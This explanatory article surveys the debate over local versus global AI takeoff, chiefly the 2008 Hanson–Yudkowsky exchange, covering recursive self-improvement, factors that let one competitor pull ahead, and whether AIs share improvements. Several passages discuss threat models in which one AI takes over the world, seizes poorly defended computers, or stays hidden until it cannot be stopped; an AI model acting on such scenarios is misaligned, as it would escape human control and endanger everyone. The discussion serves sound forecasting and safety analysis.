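# Local and Global AI Takeoff: Whether One Actor or the Whole Economy Pulls Ahead

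## What local and global takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which AI sharply accelerates economic growth. People who expect one disagree about how long it would last and who would take part. In a local takeoff, one actor's capability or output rapidly outgrows that of the rest of the world. That actor might be a single AI system, a research project, a firm or a country. In a global takeoff, many actors accelerate together, because they trade with one another and copy one another's improvements. Most imaginable cases fall between the two, and "locality" means how much of the gain ends up with one actor.

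People mean different things by a "slow" or "fast" AI takeoff. The researcher Matthew Barnett collected the definitions then in circulation in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), because people who argued for one or the other often turned out to mean something he had not expected. Most of the definitions concern speed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. His test would give the same result whether one firm or ten thousand produced the extra output.

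Other definitions of takeoff imply who pulls ahead without saying so. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this debate, defines takeoff as starting when an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as versatile as a human mind) crosses some threshold of ability. It ends when that system is superintelligent and can control the fate of civilization. Anyone who uses this definition has already assumed that a single system pulls ahead.

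### Recursive self-improvement and foom

Arguments for a local takeoff usually start from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic idea in 1965, arguing that a machine far better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on.

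Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a simple example in a 2008 blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Suppose programmers give an AI an ordinary problem, writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can put the new one into its own code. It is then better at solving the next problem, which may be to improve another of its own algorithms. Whether the improvements keep growing depends on how much further improvement each one yields. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average but keeps growing if each releases 1.0006.

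Self-improvement does not make a takeoff local by definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term very broadly. It includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, AIs that edit their own files and AIs that build new systems, and gains that fizzle out and gains that explode. Self-improvement in this sense can involve a whole industry. Barnett reports that Eric Drexler, who expects AI to arrive as a large collection of specialised services, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. Local takeoff belongs at the end of the spectrum where a single system improves only itself, with almost no outside help, while at the other end the entire world works to improve a system.

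However, faster progress widens any existing gap, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a winner-take-all dynamic among the dangers of self-improvement. If a rival stays six months behind the leader and capability doubles every year (on some scale where doubling makes sense), the rival has about 70% of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every month, the rival has less than 2%. But a rival who can copy or buy the leader's improvements may not stay six months behind.

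Yudkowsky used "foom" for the extreme case, an AI far smarter than anything else around that could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI, with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. He observed that most critics objected to the "fast" part, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part.

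### Two definitions side by side

In a 2014 response to Bostrom's book, Hanson described a scenario he found very hard to accept, which he called a "local explosion". In this scenario, a single project using a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a single machine that at first usually loses to one person with ordinary tools. Within a short time, perhaps weeks, the machine can easily take over the world.

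| | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Hanson, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or hours | A short time, such as weeks |
| Starting size | No condition | A tiny fraction of world resources |
| Who rises | One AI, far smarter than anything else around | One machine from one project |
| End point | Decades' worth of human technology in a short time | An easy takeover of the world |

Hanson described speed, small size, a single project and a final takeover together because he took the combination to be what Bostrom had in mind. The parts are also connected in Hanson's argument, where a tiny project can take over the world within weeks only if it innovates faster than everyone else put together. But they are distinct, and any of them can be absent while others are present.

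A takeoff can be fast without one actor pulling ahead. Hanson expects world output to double on a timescale of months once people can run software emulations of human brains, which he calls ems, but he expects a whole economy of them. One actor can also pull ahead more slowly. Suppose a firm starts with 1% of world output and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. After about twenty years, it would produce more than half of world output, though its growth would be too slow for anyone to call it foom.

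How much an actor must grow to outproduce the rest of the world depends on its starting size. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. A country that already produces a fifth of the world's output would need only a fourfold increase to match everyone else combined, if the others stand still. A good argument that a tiny project could not pull ahead may therefore be weak when applied to such a country.

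Using a single project as the unit of comparison is also a choice, since several laboratories in one country might pull ahead of the rest of the world together without any one of them pulling ahead of the others.

A firm could produce most of the world's goods without taking over, and continue to pay its taxes. Christiano thought such a firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Another reader in Grace's group pointed out that a project might not need half of world output to dominate if it controlled the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

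Hanson's full scenario requires every part to hold at once, so a low probability for the whole doesn't show which parts are unlikely. Someone who gives it a 1% chance can still think it quite likely that some firm or country will pull far ahead.

### Unit, quantity and comparison

Hanson stated the disagreement more exactly in a remark recorded on a wiki page, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. The issue was how fast a single AI system would improve at many kinds of task, relative to "the entire rest of the world at that time". He did not dispute that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. Any claim about locality needs to specify a unit, a quantity and a comparison, because changing any of them may change the answer. Hanson's unit is one AI system, his quantity is growth in ability across many tasks, and his comparison is with everyone else at that later date.

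A toy example shows how locality differs from speed. Suppose ten actors each produce 10 units a year, and a year later world output has risen from 100 units to 1,000. In a global takeoff, every actor might grow tenfold, to 100, and still have a tenth of the total. In a very local one, a single actor might grow ninetyfold, to 900, while the other nine produce about 11 each. World output doubles roughly every three and a half months in both cases, so someone who saw only the world total could not tell them apart. The local case would hardly look like a takeoff to the nine actors left behind, because their output would have grown by 11%, which is a very good year by ordinary standards.

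Whether a takeoff counts as local or global can also depend on whether we compare firms or countries. Suppose the same ten actors are firms, five in each of two countries. If the five in one country finish the year with an output of 180 each and the five in the other with 20 each, no firm has even a fifth of world output, but one country has nine tenths of it. An economist who compares firms would call this takeoff fairly global, but a defence ministry in the poorer country would not, because it compares countries.

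The quantity being measured also matters. One firm might sell access to its AI so cheaply that the AI does most of the world's mental work while the firm earns very little. The takeoff would then be local by share of work done but not by share of revenue. A commenter on Barnett's post raised a version of this problem without resolving it, arguing that if AI becomes a commodity, its makers won't profit from it, so their profits are a poor guide to progress.

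Bostrom and Hanson compare an AI project with the world at different dates. Bostrom's takeoff ends with an intelligence vastly greater than that of contemporary humanity combined, where "contemporary" means humanity as it was in 2014. Hanson compares the project with the rest of the world at the time, including whatever tools others have by then. If everyone else also has excellent AI, a project that has passed Bostrom's mark may still be an ordinary competitor. A claim that one actor has outgrown the world therefore has to use Hanson's comparison.

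### Locality as an axis of its own

Barnett gave the distinction its own entry in his list. He credited the terms "individual takeoff" and "collective takeoff" to the AI researcher Kaj Sotala and treated them as roughly synonymous with local and global takeoff. He also warned against calling Hanson's view "slow", since Hanson rejects very uneven growth between projects but accepts very rapid growth overall.

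A summary comment beneath the post reduces the list to three main axes: locality, wall-clock time, and the path of world output compared with its past trend. On the locality axis, a single project may far outpace the rest of the world, or projects may never differ extremely across all tasks, in which case many actors share the cognitive effort. Under this scheme, a person has to state a position on each axis, and the term "fast takeoff" doesn't specify one on locality.

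Another commenter divided global takeoff into two kinds. In a collective takeoff, the accelerating systems do not compete with one another, at least in the short term. In a multipolar takeoff they do, and the competition may speed them up. "Global" covers both cases because it means only that many actors advance together, whether or not they compete.

### Words for the outcome

Two other terms describe where power ends up, though writers often use them as synonyms for a local takeoff. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world republic would count, so a singleton need not grow out of one AI project.

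*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has separate columns for an intelligence explosion, one project's sudden lead over everyone else combined, and a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano has a yes for the explosion and a no for the other two. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a yes for everything except the sudden lead. The page is tentative, with question marks in several cells and a note that Kokotajlo's row combines several scenarios. According to the page, his combination may also be unstable, since an actor with a decisive advantage could probably soon turn it into a large lead in AI. Still, well-informed people evidently combine these beliefs differently.

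An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The terms come from international relations, where a world with one centre of power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more than two is multipolar, according to the EA Forum wiki (2021). Writers on AI often use "multipolar" more loosely, for any outcome that is not unipolar. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines it perhaps most loosely, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that standard, even the ten-actor world where one actor produces nine tenths of everything is multipolar, as long as that actor leaves the other nine in charge of their own affairs.

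## How the distinction arose in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky held the exchange in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson's first posts were already about whether one small group could outgrow everyone else. The exchange also covered biology, economics and the nature of abstraction, and Hanson did not write that "the real sticking point seems to be locality" until 7 December.

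### UberTool and Engelbart's team

On 12 November, in *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson pointed out that some tools help improve other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can get better together, especially when the loop is short and each link is strong. Such bursts of improvement usually end quickly. Hanson counted only three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate.

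UberTool is an imaginary company that has found a promising set of such tools. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, especially those that make its own tool developers more productive. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries.

Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, since the prize was so large that a tiny chance might justify investing. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard.

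The next day Hanson gave a real example. Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, published a plan in 1962 for using computers to augment human intellect, and then led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated tools including the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to carrying out an UberTool plan, though he never suggested that his team might take over the world. He had also started with a remarkably good idea of what the tools would look like.

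Engelbart's team didn't come close to displacing anyone. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams*, on 15 November, Hanson argued that a few more key insights would not have saved it. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If UberTool would fail for this reason, Hanson asked, why expect a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, to succeed?

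Engelbart is an imperfect test of the UberTool plan because he showed his inventions to the public instead of hoarding them. Yudkowsky later acknowledged this but thought Engelbart would have failed even if he had kept everything in-house.

### What lets the best competitor win by more

Hanson then took a more general approach in *Friendliness Factors* (16 November 2008). He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm finishes ahead of the second best, the average and the worst.

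| Factor | How it works | Effect on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Competitors with different means get different results | Widens |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins help a competitor to win again | Widens |
| Grabbing first | Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Widens |
| Effort | Competitors work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares results | Widens |
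| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones | Widens |
| Legal barriers | The law may stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens |
| Interdependence | Firms need one another's inputs, so suppliers gain when a customer wins | Narrows |
| Information leaks | Rivals learn what the best competitor did and copy it | Narrows |
| Shared standards | Rivals with similar designs can make better use of leaks | Narrows |
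| Antitrust | Society stops a few competitors from winning too much | Narrows |
| Niches | Each competitor can survive by adapting to a different market | Narrows |
| Number of competitors | The best beats the average by more but the second best by less | Depends on the comparison |
| Sharing deals | Firms that own parts of one another mind losing less, but also share more information | Mixed |
| Sensitivity to quality | Demand may respond strongly or weakly to a better product | Depends on the market |
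| Network effects | Users may prefer the same product regardless of its quality | Depends on the market |

The number of competitors is the least obvious factor. When there are many, the winner can be far ahead of the typical competitor but only slightly ahead of the runner-up. The tallest of a thousand people, for example, is far above average height but probably only slightly taller than the second tallest, while the tallest of three may be well above both of the others.

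Hanson thought these factors had shifted over time to favour smaller gaps. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas success was much less unequal with farming and industry. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because of shared standards.

In the comments that the book reprints, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more. He thought gaps would widen if competitors had very different designs, or if one competitor could get exclusive control of a resource. For example, an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them, whereas many people can use a good design at once unless a patent prevents it. He also proposed "recursivity", meaning roughly how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

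Most of Yudkowsky's other additions would narrow the gaps between competitors. Competitors who share values, or who don't think they are racing for a single great prize, are more likely to share information. They can make binding agreements to split the proceeds, outsiders can limit how much anyone wins, and a successful competitor may divide into several different ones. He added that a competitor that doesn't want a superior position probably won't get one. Hanson edited the list to include many of these suggestions, so Yudkowsky probably influenced its entries on antitrust and sharing deals.

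Yudkowsky also objected to the title, writing that it was "needlessly confusing" to call the post "Friendliness Factors" rather than "Local vs. Global Takeoff". By a friendly AI he meant one with good values and behaviour. One mind could be more powerful than all others and still be friendly in that sense, so a list of reasons why one competitor might pull ahead was not about friendliness. Hanson apologised and reworded a sentence but kept the title.

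The list gives no sizes for the effects, so two people can accept all of it and still expect opposite kinds of takeoff. Yudkowsky put most weight on differences in design, recursivity and cumulative advantage. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

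### The estimates of 18 November

Two days later, in *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Programmers might write it directly, using a few big insights and many small ones, or people might build it by emulating human brains. Long-term historical trends offered suggestive but not strong evidence about the future. Some people should already be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly.

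Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly about which method would succeed first, with Hanson favouring emulation and Yudkowsky direct coding. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

Only the first of these figures is a person's report of his own belief. The second is also only a lower bound, and Yudkowsky's later posts suggest that he thought a sudden local rise much more likely than 10%. Both figures are about a hand-coded system, so they are awkward to apply to today's large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and are neither hand-coded nor copied from a particular brain.

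Hanson traced the disagreement to method. He relied on concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own, so Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to make the case. When Yudkowsky did not follow with a full statement, Hanson wrote one for him in *AI Go Foom*. In Hanson's version of the argument, a machine should improve faster than a human brain can because it can change its own code and hardware. A system with a higher growth rate eventually wins even if it starts behind, and with a large enough growth advantage, a single computer could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days.

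This summary includes a premise about speed but also needs one about locality, because an actor with a higher growth rate eventually wins only if the others don't acquire that rate first. Yudkowsky restated his position as a claim about what happens when an AI puts much of its output into improving itself. He thought the result would be either a flat curve or a foom.

### Why Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive"

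Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example at length on 26 November, in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. As with the nuclear pile, he focused on whether each gain led to enough further gains. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can optimize its own code and become perhaps 50% faster. But the faster compiler is no better at finding new optimizations, so the process stops after one round.

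Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had the same weakness. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the intellectual work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. The software does nothing for the hidden mental work of thinking up good sentences and arguments. The same would hold for a scientist who uses a computer to type up ideas he had in the shower. In an earlier post, Yudkowsky had imagined a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click, and he thought such a tool might not have had this weakness.

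The size of the outside world also made it harder for one team to pull ahead. In Yudkowsky's example, a team gets a 50% boost in productivity, which leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together these make the team about 67% more productive, but the world outside has a thousand times as many brains. Even a team with much better tools would get most of its technology from others. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

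Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on the importance of the outside community, but they differed over whether an AI could do without it. Yudkowsky thought it could if the tool was itself a mind and successive improvements let it automate more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders now do.

Hanson asked why only changes to the mind's own architecture should count as recursive, since many innovations have opened up new things to improve. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers receive computers from ten years in the future, but none of the knowledge behind them. He guessed that chips would then double in speed every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, which would mean that better computers speed up chip design only weakly.

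He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. With engineers who think at a constant speed, let computing speed *s* grow with time *t* as *s* = *e*^*t*. If the engineers run on their own chips, *s* depends instead on *y*, the thinking time they have put in so far, and they accumulate thinking time at the rate *s*. This gives

d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

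which becomes infinite at a finite time *C*. In rough terms, speed doubles after eighteen months, then after nine, then after four and a half, so that endless doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky said that physical limits would stop this long before infinity and that the scenario was unrealistic anyway. He meant it to show how different a strong loop is from a weak one.

Hanson objected that the model left out standard factors that even the simplest growth models include. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet overall growth is usually still steady and exponential. This is a good reason not to use the equation to predict a date, but it doesn't settle whether AI research would be one of the rare exceptions.

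Even if the equation were right, it would not make the takeoff local, because Yudkowsky applied it to a whole civilization running on its own chips, in which every firm would speed up together. For one project to pull ahead, the whole feedback loop has to run inside that project. Yudkowsky had stated this condition at the end of the Engelbart post, where he wrote that a concentrated foom has to include as many of the processes that drive it as possible.

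Yudkowsky developed the idea the next day in *Total Nano Domination*. He observed that people had used computers to improve computers for decades, yet no individual, group or country had turned this into a sustained lead and taken over the world. A software team still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and its secret improvements can't make the chips or electricity better or cheaper. As a project does more of its own manufacturing and research, he argued, it depends less on outsiders, and a small lead becomes more dangerous to its rivals. Hanson commented that Yudkowsky finally seemed to be laying out the heart of his argument.

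Hanson replied on the same day by reposting parts of a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*. He thought futurists habitually picture groups as far too self-sufficient. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and the trading groups remain much more capable.

### Each man's account of the other's scenario

On 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson considered most likely, warning that he might have got it mostly or entirely wrong. In that future, there is a large and diverse population of AIs, each at or above human level in its own field. Together they may be more competent than any human, but no single AI is. They trade knowledge and even skills. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy then "undergo a collective FOOM of self-improvement" that no participant could manage alone.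 The benefits spread through a global economy of suppliers and trading partners, including existing people and companies, whose share of it may shrink. Growth still looks like compound interest, but with a much shorter doubling time.

Yudkowsky gave this fairly full description of a global takeoff, but he thought it would not happen. He doubted that an AI could do something like biology research at a human level without being able to learn many other jobs. He also expected AIs with different designs to have great trouble trading what they had learned.

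In *Wrapping Up*, published on 7 December, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario in terms close to the "local explosion" he would describe in 2014. The AI grows over only a few weeks, "via largely internal means". It is never both weak and visible, so nobody has a chance to destroy it. Hanson found it hard to imagine one project getting so far ahead of the others if developers had real customers, followed common standards and shared content (his term for the many small modular parts of a system).

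Hanson therefore thought the dispute came down to architecture, the most important and least modular features of a system, and to how much architectural insights matter and how quickly one project can find them. This applied the "lumpy design" entry in his list of 16 November to AI. He supposed that a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so helping the project find the next. The total gain would be a factor of about a million, which he thought "nowhere near enough".

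Whether he was right depends on whether the project has to outproduce the whole world or only the rest of the AI field. A millionfold gain would let a team of ten do the work of ten million people. That is a small fraction of the world's workforce, but far more than the number of people working on AI in 2008, so the team could do more AI research than everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky replied beneath the post that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not pull far ahead of one another than that AIs as a group would not pull far ahead of humans. He had made a similar point on 3 December, when he wrote that even if AIs shared all their improvements, biological brains still could not use them. On this view, a takeoff could be global among AIs and still leave all humans behind.

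The next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's emphasis on "a few weeks". He argued that a week sounds short to a person but is long enough for an ordinary processor to perform about a million billion operations, one after another. This supports the speed of his scenario but leaves open whether other projects could keep up.

According to LessWrong, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky summarized their disagreement in a separate post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he predicted a "local hard takeoff" and said Hanson predicted a "nonlocal economic acceleration". Whichever happened, he wrote, people would afterwards find a precedent for it, comparing a local takeoff to the origin of life or a nonlocal acceleration to the invention of agriculture.

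## Theoretical arguments over whether improvements stay in one project

In *Hard Takeoff* (2 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI's progress would include sudden jumps, and left the question of locality for the next day. His and Hanson's arguments about locality since then depend on four questions: whether AIs can share their improvements, whether a capable AI must be general, whether progress comes in a few large steps, and how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

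### Whether AIs can share what they learn

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky gave reasons to think that AIs would continue to have trouble trading cognitive content, his term for the understanding a program has extracted from data. In 2008, for example, someone building a chess program could download databases of past games but couldn't plug another program's understanding of those games into their own.

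Suppose two AIs run identical code and each sees an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. They could start a common language by looking at the same apple together, but someone would have to design that language. If the AIs also have different architectures, designing it takes so much work that each would do better to learn from the raw data itself. Cheaper computing makes relearning even more attractive.

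Yudkowsky thought the same barriers applied to improvements in code, because an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. General insights are easier to sell, but the buyer must understand an insight well enough to build it in, and an AI that can do this can already do AI theory. Yudkowsky expected the fastest part of a takeoff to begin at about that point, so a market in insights would open too late to stop an AI from keeping its improvements and the further gains they made possible. He allowed an exception for AIs of one design that programmers had built to trade with each other, and he doubted that superintelligences would have trouble translating improvements between designs for long.

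This claim is stronger than the claim that firms keep secrets because, if true, even owners who wanted to share their improvements would gain little by doing so.

Hanson answered three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that almost every technology starts in a wide variety of styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. Few people now remember steam-powered cars or mail by pneumatic tube. People learn what works by building and using a technology, and the advantages of scale lock in the popular designs. He thought AI had so many incompatible architectures because visionaries and academics had little reason to make theirs compatible, whereas commercial software firms try much harder to follow standards. He also thought no architecture would get far on raw data alone. Builders would need a lot of accumulated content, and loners who started from scratch would rarely beat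 groups that shared it.

Hanson was right about convergence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong retrospective, scores the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013 and gives him a clear win on sharing. AI developers have mostly settled on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text. Developers also routinely fine-tune networks that others have trained, adapting them to new tasks with a little more training. They can join a vision network to a language network, and can sometimes even merge two fine-tuned versions of one network into a working network by averaging their weights, the numbers set by training.

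Several commenters on the retrospective disputed this verdict. Averaging works only if the networks share a starting point and early training, which the models of two rival laboratories generally do not. Developers also tended to train each new large model from scratch, which one commenter thought would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky. Another argued that the modern equivalent of an AI's source code is its weights, not the transformer design. If one model's weights come to encode a better way of reasoning, nobody can extract that part and add it to a rival model. Others replied that a developer can train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation, and that hobbyists were already using GPT-4's outputs to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA models.

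Both sides of this exchange may be right. Moving a particular piece of learned content between unrelated models was still hard in 2023, roughly as Yudkowsky had predicted. But a rival can also benefit from the leader's gains by reading the paper, hiring the engineer, starting from published weights, or training on the leader's outputs. Which of these the rival uses doesn't matter for locality, as long as it gets most of the benefit.

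However, most of these routes depend on what the leader chooses to publish, sell or release. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied on a technical barrier, but if gains stay in one project today, it will more likely be because the project keeps them secret. How well laboratories can do that is an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, already listed secrecy beside incompatible designs, suggesting that leading projects might withhold their research for the same reasons that hedge funds hide their methods. He also acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their makers shared improvements. This, together with Hanson's argument, had moved him towards thinking that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

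### One general mind or many specialists

If every AI were a specialist, none could improve itself for long without buying from the others. An AI that designed chips would need one that wrote software and another that ran experiments, so growth would almost have to be global. An AI that could do all of these jobs might keep improving on its own.

Yudkowsky expected the second because he thought each human ability is the product of many specialised parts of the brain passing information along. He compared an AI with human-level skill in a single field to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A machine can beat people at chess in an inhuman way, as IBM's Deep Blue did. But he thought other work, such as biology research, would take a whole mind because it requires forming new hypotheses and planning over long periods.

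Hanson compares intelligence to a large box of tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones.

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described an AI future along these lines. As summarized in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Drexler's main safety concern was large collections of AI services rather than a single agent. One service might model the world, another might make plans, and a third might make decisions, each passing its output to the next. Each service has limited resources and pursues a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Some services can develop and train others, so the collection can improve itself even if no single service can improve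 itself.

Large language models are evidence against the view that AI would advance through specialised systems. In May 2022 Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that recent systems had relatively simple architectures and performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, though they were still far from displacing people in any substantial fraction of their work. Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", and that GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for.

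The retrospective found no clear statement of that argument in the debate. Yudkowsky had predicted that a human-level AI would be broad, but hadn't clearly predicted that a simple design would be enough. Still, someone who believed Hanson in 2008 would probably have been more surprised by GPT-3 than someone who believed Yudkowsky. At the time, Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Modern language models work without Cyc, and the retrospective scores that prediction in Yudkowsky's favor.

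So the generality premise has held up well, but it supports a local takeoff less than it may seem to. One general model could do the whole job of improving AI, but several firms can each build such a model. Customers across the economy, including those who build AI themselves, can also buy one. And a rival who copies a general model gets all its abilities at once, rather than the single skill of a specialist model.

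Part of Drexler's picture may also be right. Developers now adapt general models into many separate services, so an economy of AI services can exist without a separately trained AI for each one. If thousands of firms sell the services and a handful supply the underlying models, this economy will look global by the number of sellers but much more local by the number of suppliers.

### A few large steps or thousands of small ones

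Hanson made his fullest case in the 2014 response to Bostrom's book where he described the "local explosion". Bostrom had drawn a graph in which one system's ability rises past an ordinary person's and then past all of humanity's combined, while the lines for the person and humanity stay flat. Hanson took the flat lines to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve in the meantime. He wrote that the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can, and asked what would give one small project such a huge advantage.

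Hanson defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He argued that human brains do these tasks with a large stock of well-honed modules, and that most tasks use many modules at once. This is enough to explain why some people are better than others at almost everything, because a person whose modules happen to be good on average will do well on most tasks. If so, there is no single place where an engineer could improve intelligence. A system that innovates much better than others across a wide range of tasks would need much better versions of perhaps thousands of modules. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

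Suppose a system's ability is the average quality of 1,000 modules. A project that doubles the quality of one module raises the system's ability by 0.1%, and it has to double all the others before ability doubles. But if it finds a better way for every module to learn, and each becomes 10% better, that one discovery raises ability by 10%. Hanson thinks such discoveries are rare and mostly modest. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen the choice between two reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

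He also denied that feedback would favour the project. Better software makes it easier to write better software, just as much outside the project as inside it. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its work, but also gives up the revenue it needs to grow. He compared Bostrom's readers to people in the year 1000 who have heard that something called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. They might imagine industry as an object that one blacksmith could forge and wave about in the city square, commanding everyone to bow down.

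The point about feedback is convincing as long as everyone can buy the same tools. It is weaker if a laboratory reserves its best AI for its own researchers, because the feedback is then stronger inside the laboratory than outside it. The laboratory still has to pay for its research, but it could do this by selling an older model.

Hanson's evidence that progress comes in small steps is mostly historical. In the AI Impacts interview he mentioned that the performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, the most-cited academic papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. Progress is smoother still because a big idea needs many small insights, as he had stressed in the case of Engelbart. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best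 Go players, was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* he said that he could change his mind if citations in recent machine learning research were unusually concentrated in a few papers. This test is probably not very sensitive. By his own account, citations are about equally concentrated in every academic field, which may reflect how academics cite more than how their fields advance. The test would also miss a breakthrough that a laboratory keeps secret, which is the case that matters most for a local takeoff, because secret work gets no citations.

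*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) begins with Marx and Engels, who expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Hanson had previously argued that a local foom was unlikely because innovation rarely comes in large enough lumps. Drexler argued similarly that one system was unlikely to do a large share of all tasks. Language models count against Drexler's argument because a single model does a very large lump of tasks. But its makers could have developed it through thousands of small improvements, in which case it would not count against Hanson's argument.

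Yudkowsky replied that the number of minds working on a problem is a poor guide to how much innovation they produce. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees don't equal one human. Ten thousand researchers working for a year can't do what a hundred can do in a hundred years. And a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field, Yudkowsky wrote, are not like a single mind that has read them all and can connect them directly. If he is right, the rest of the world gains little advantage over the project from having far more minds.

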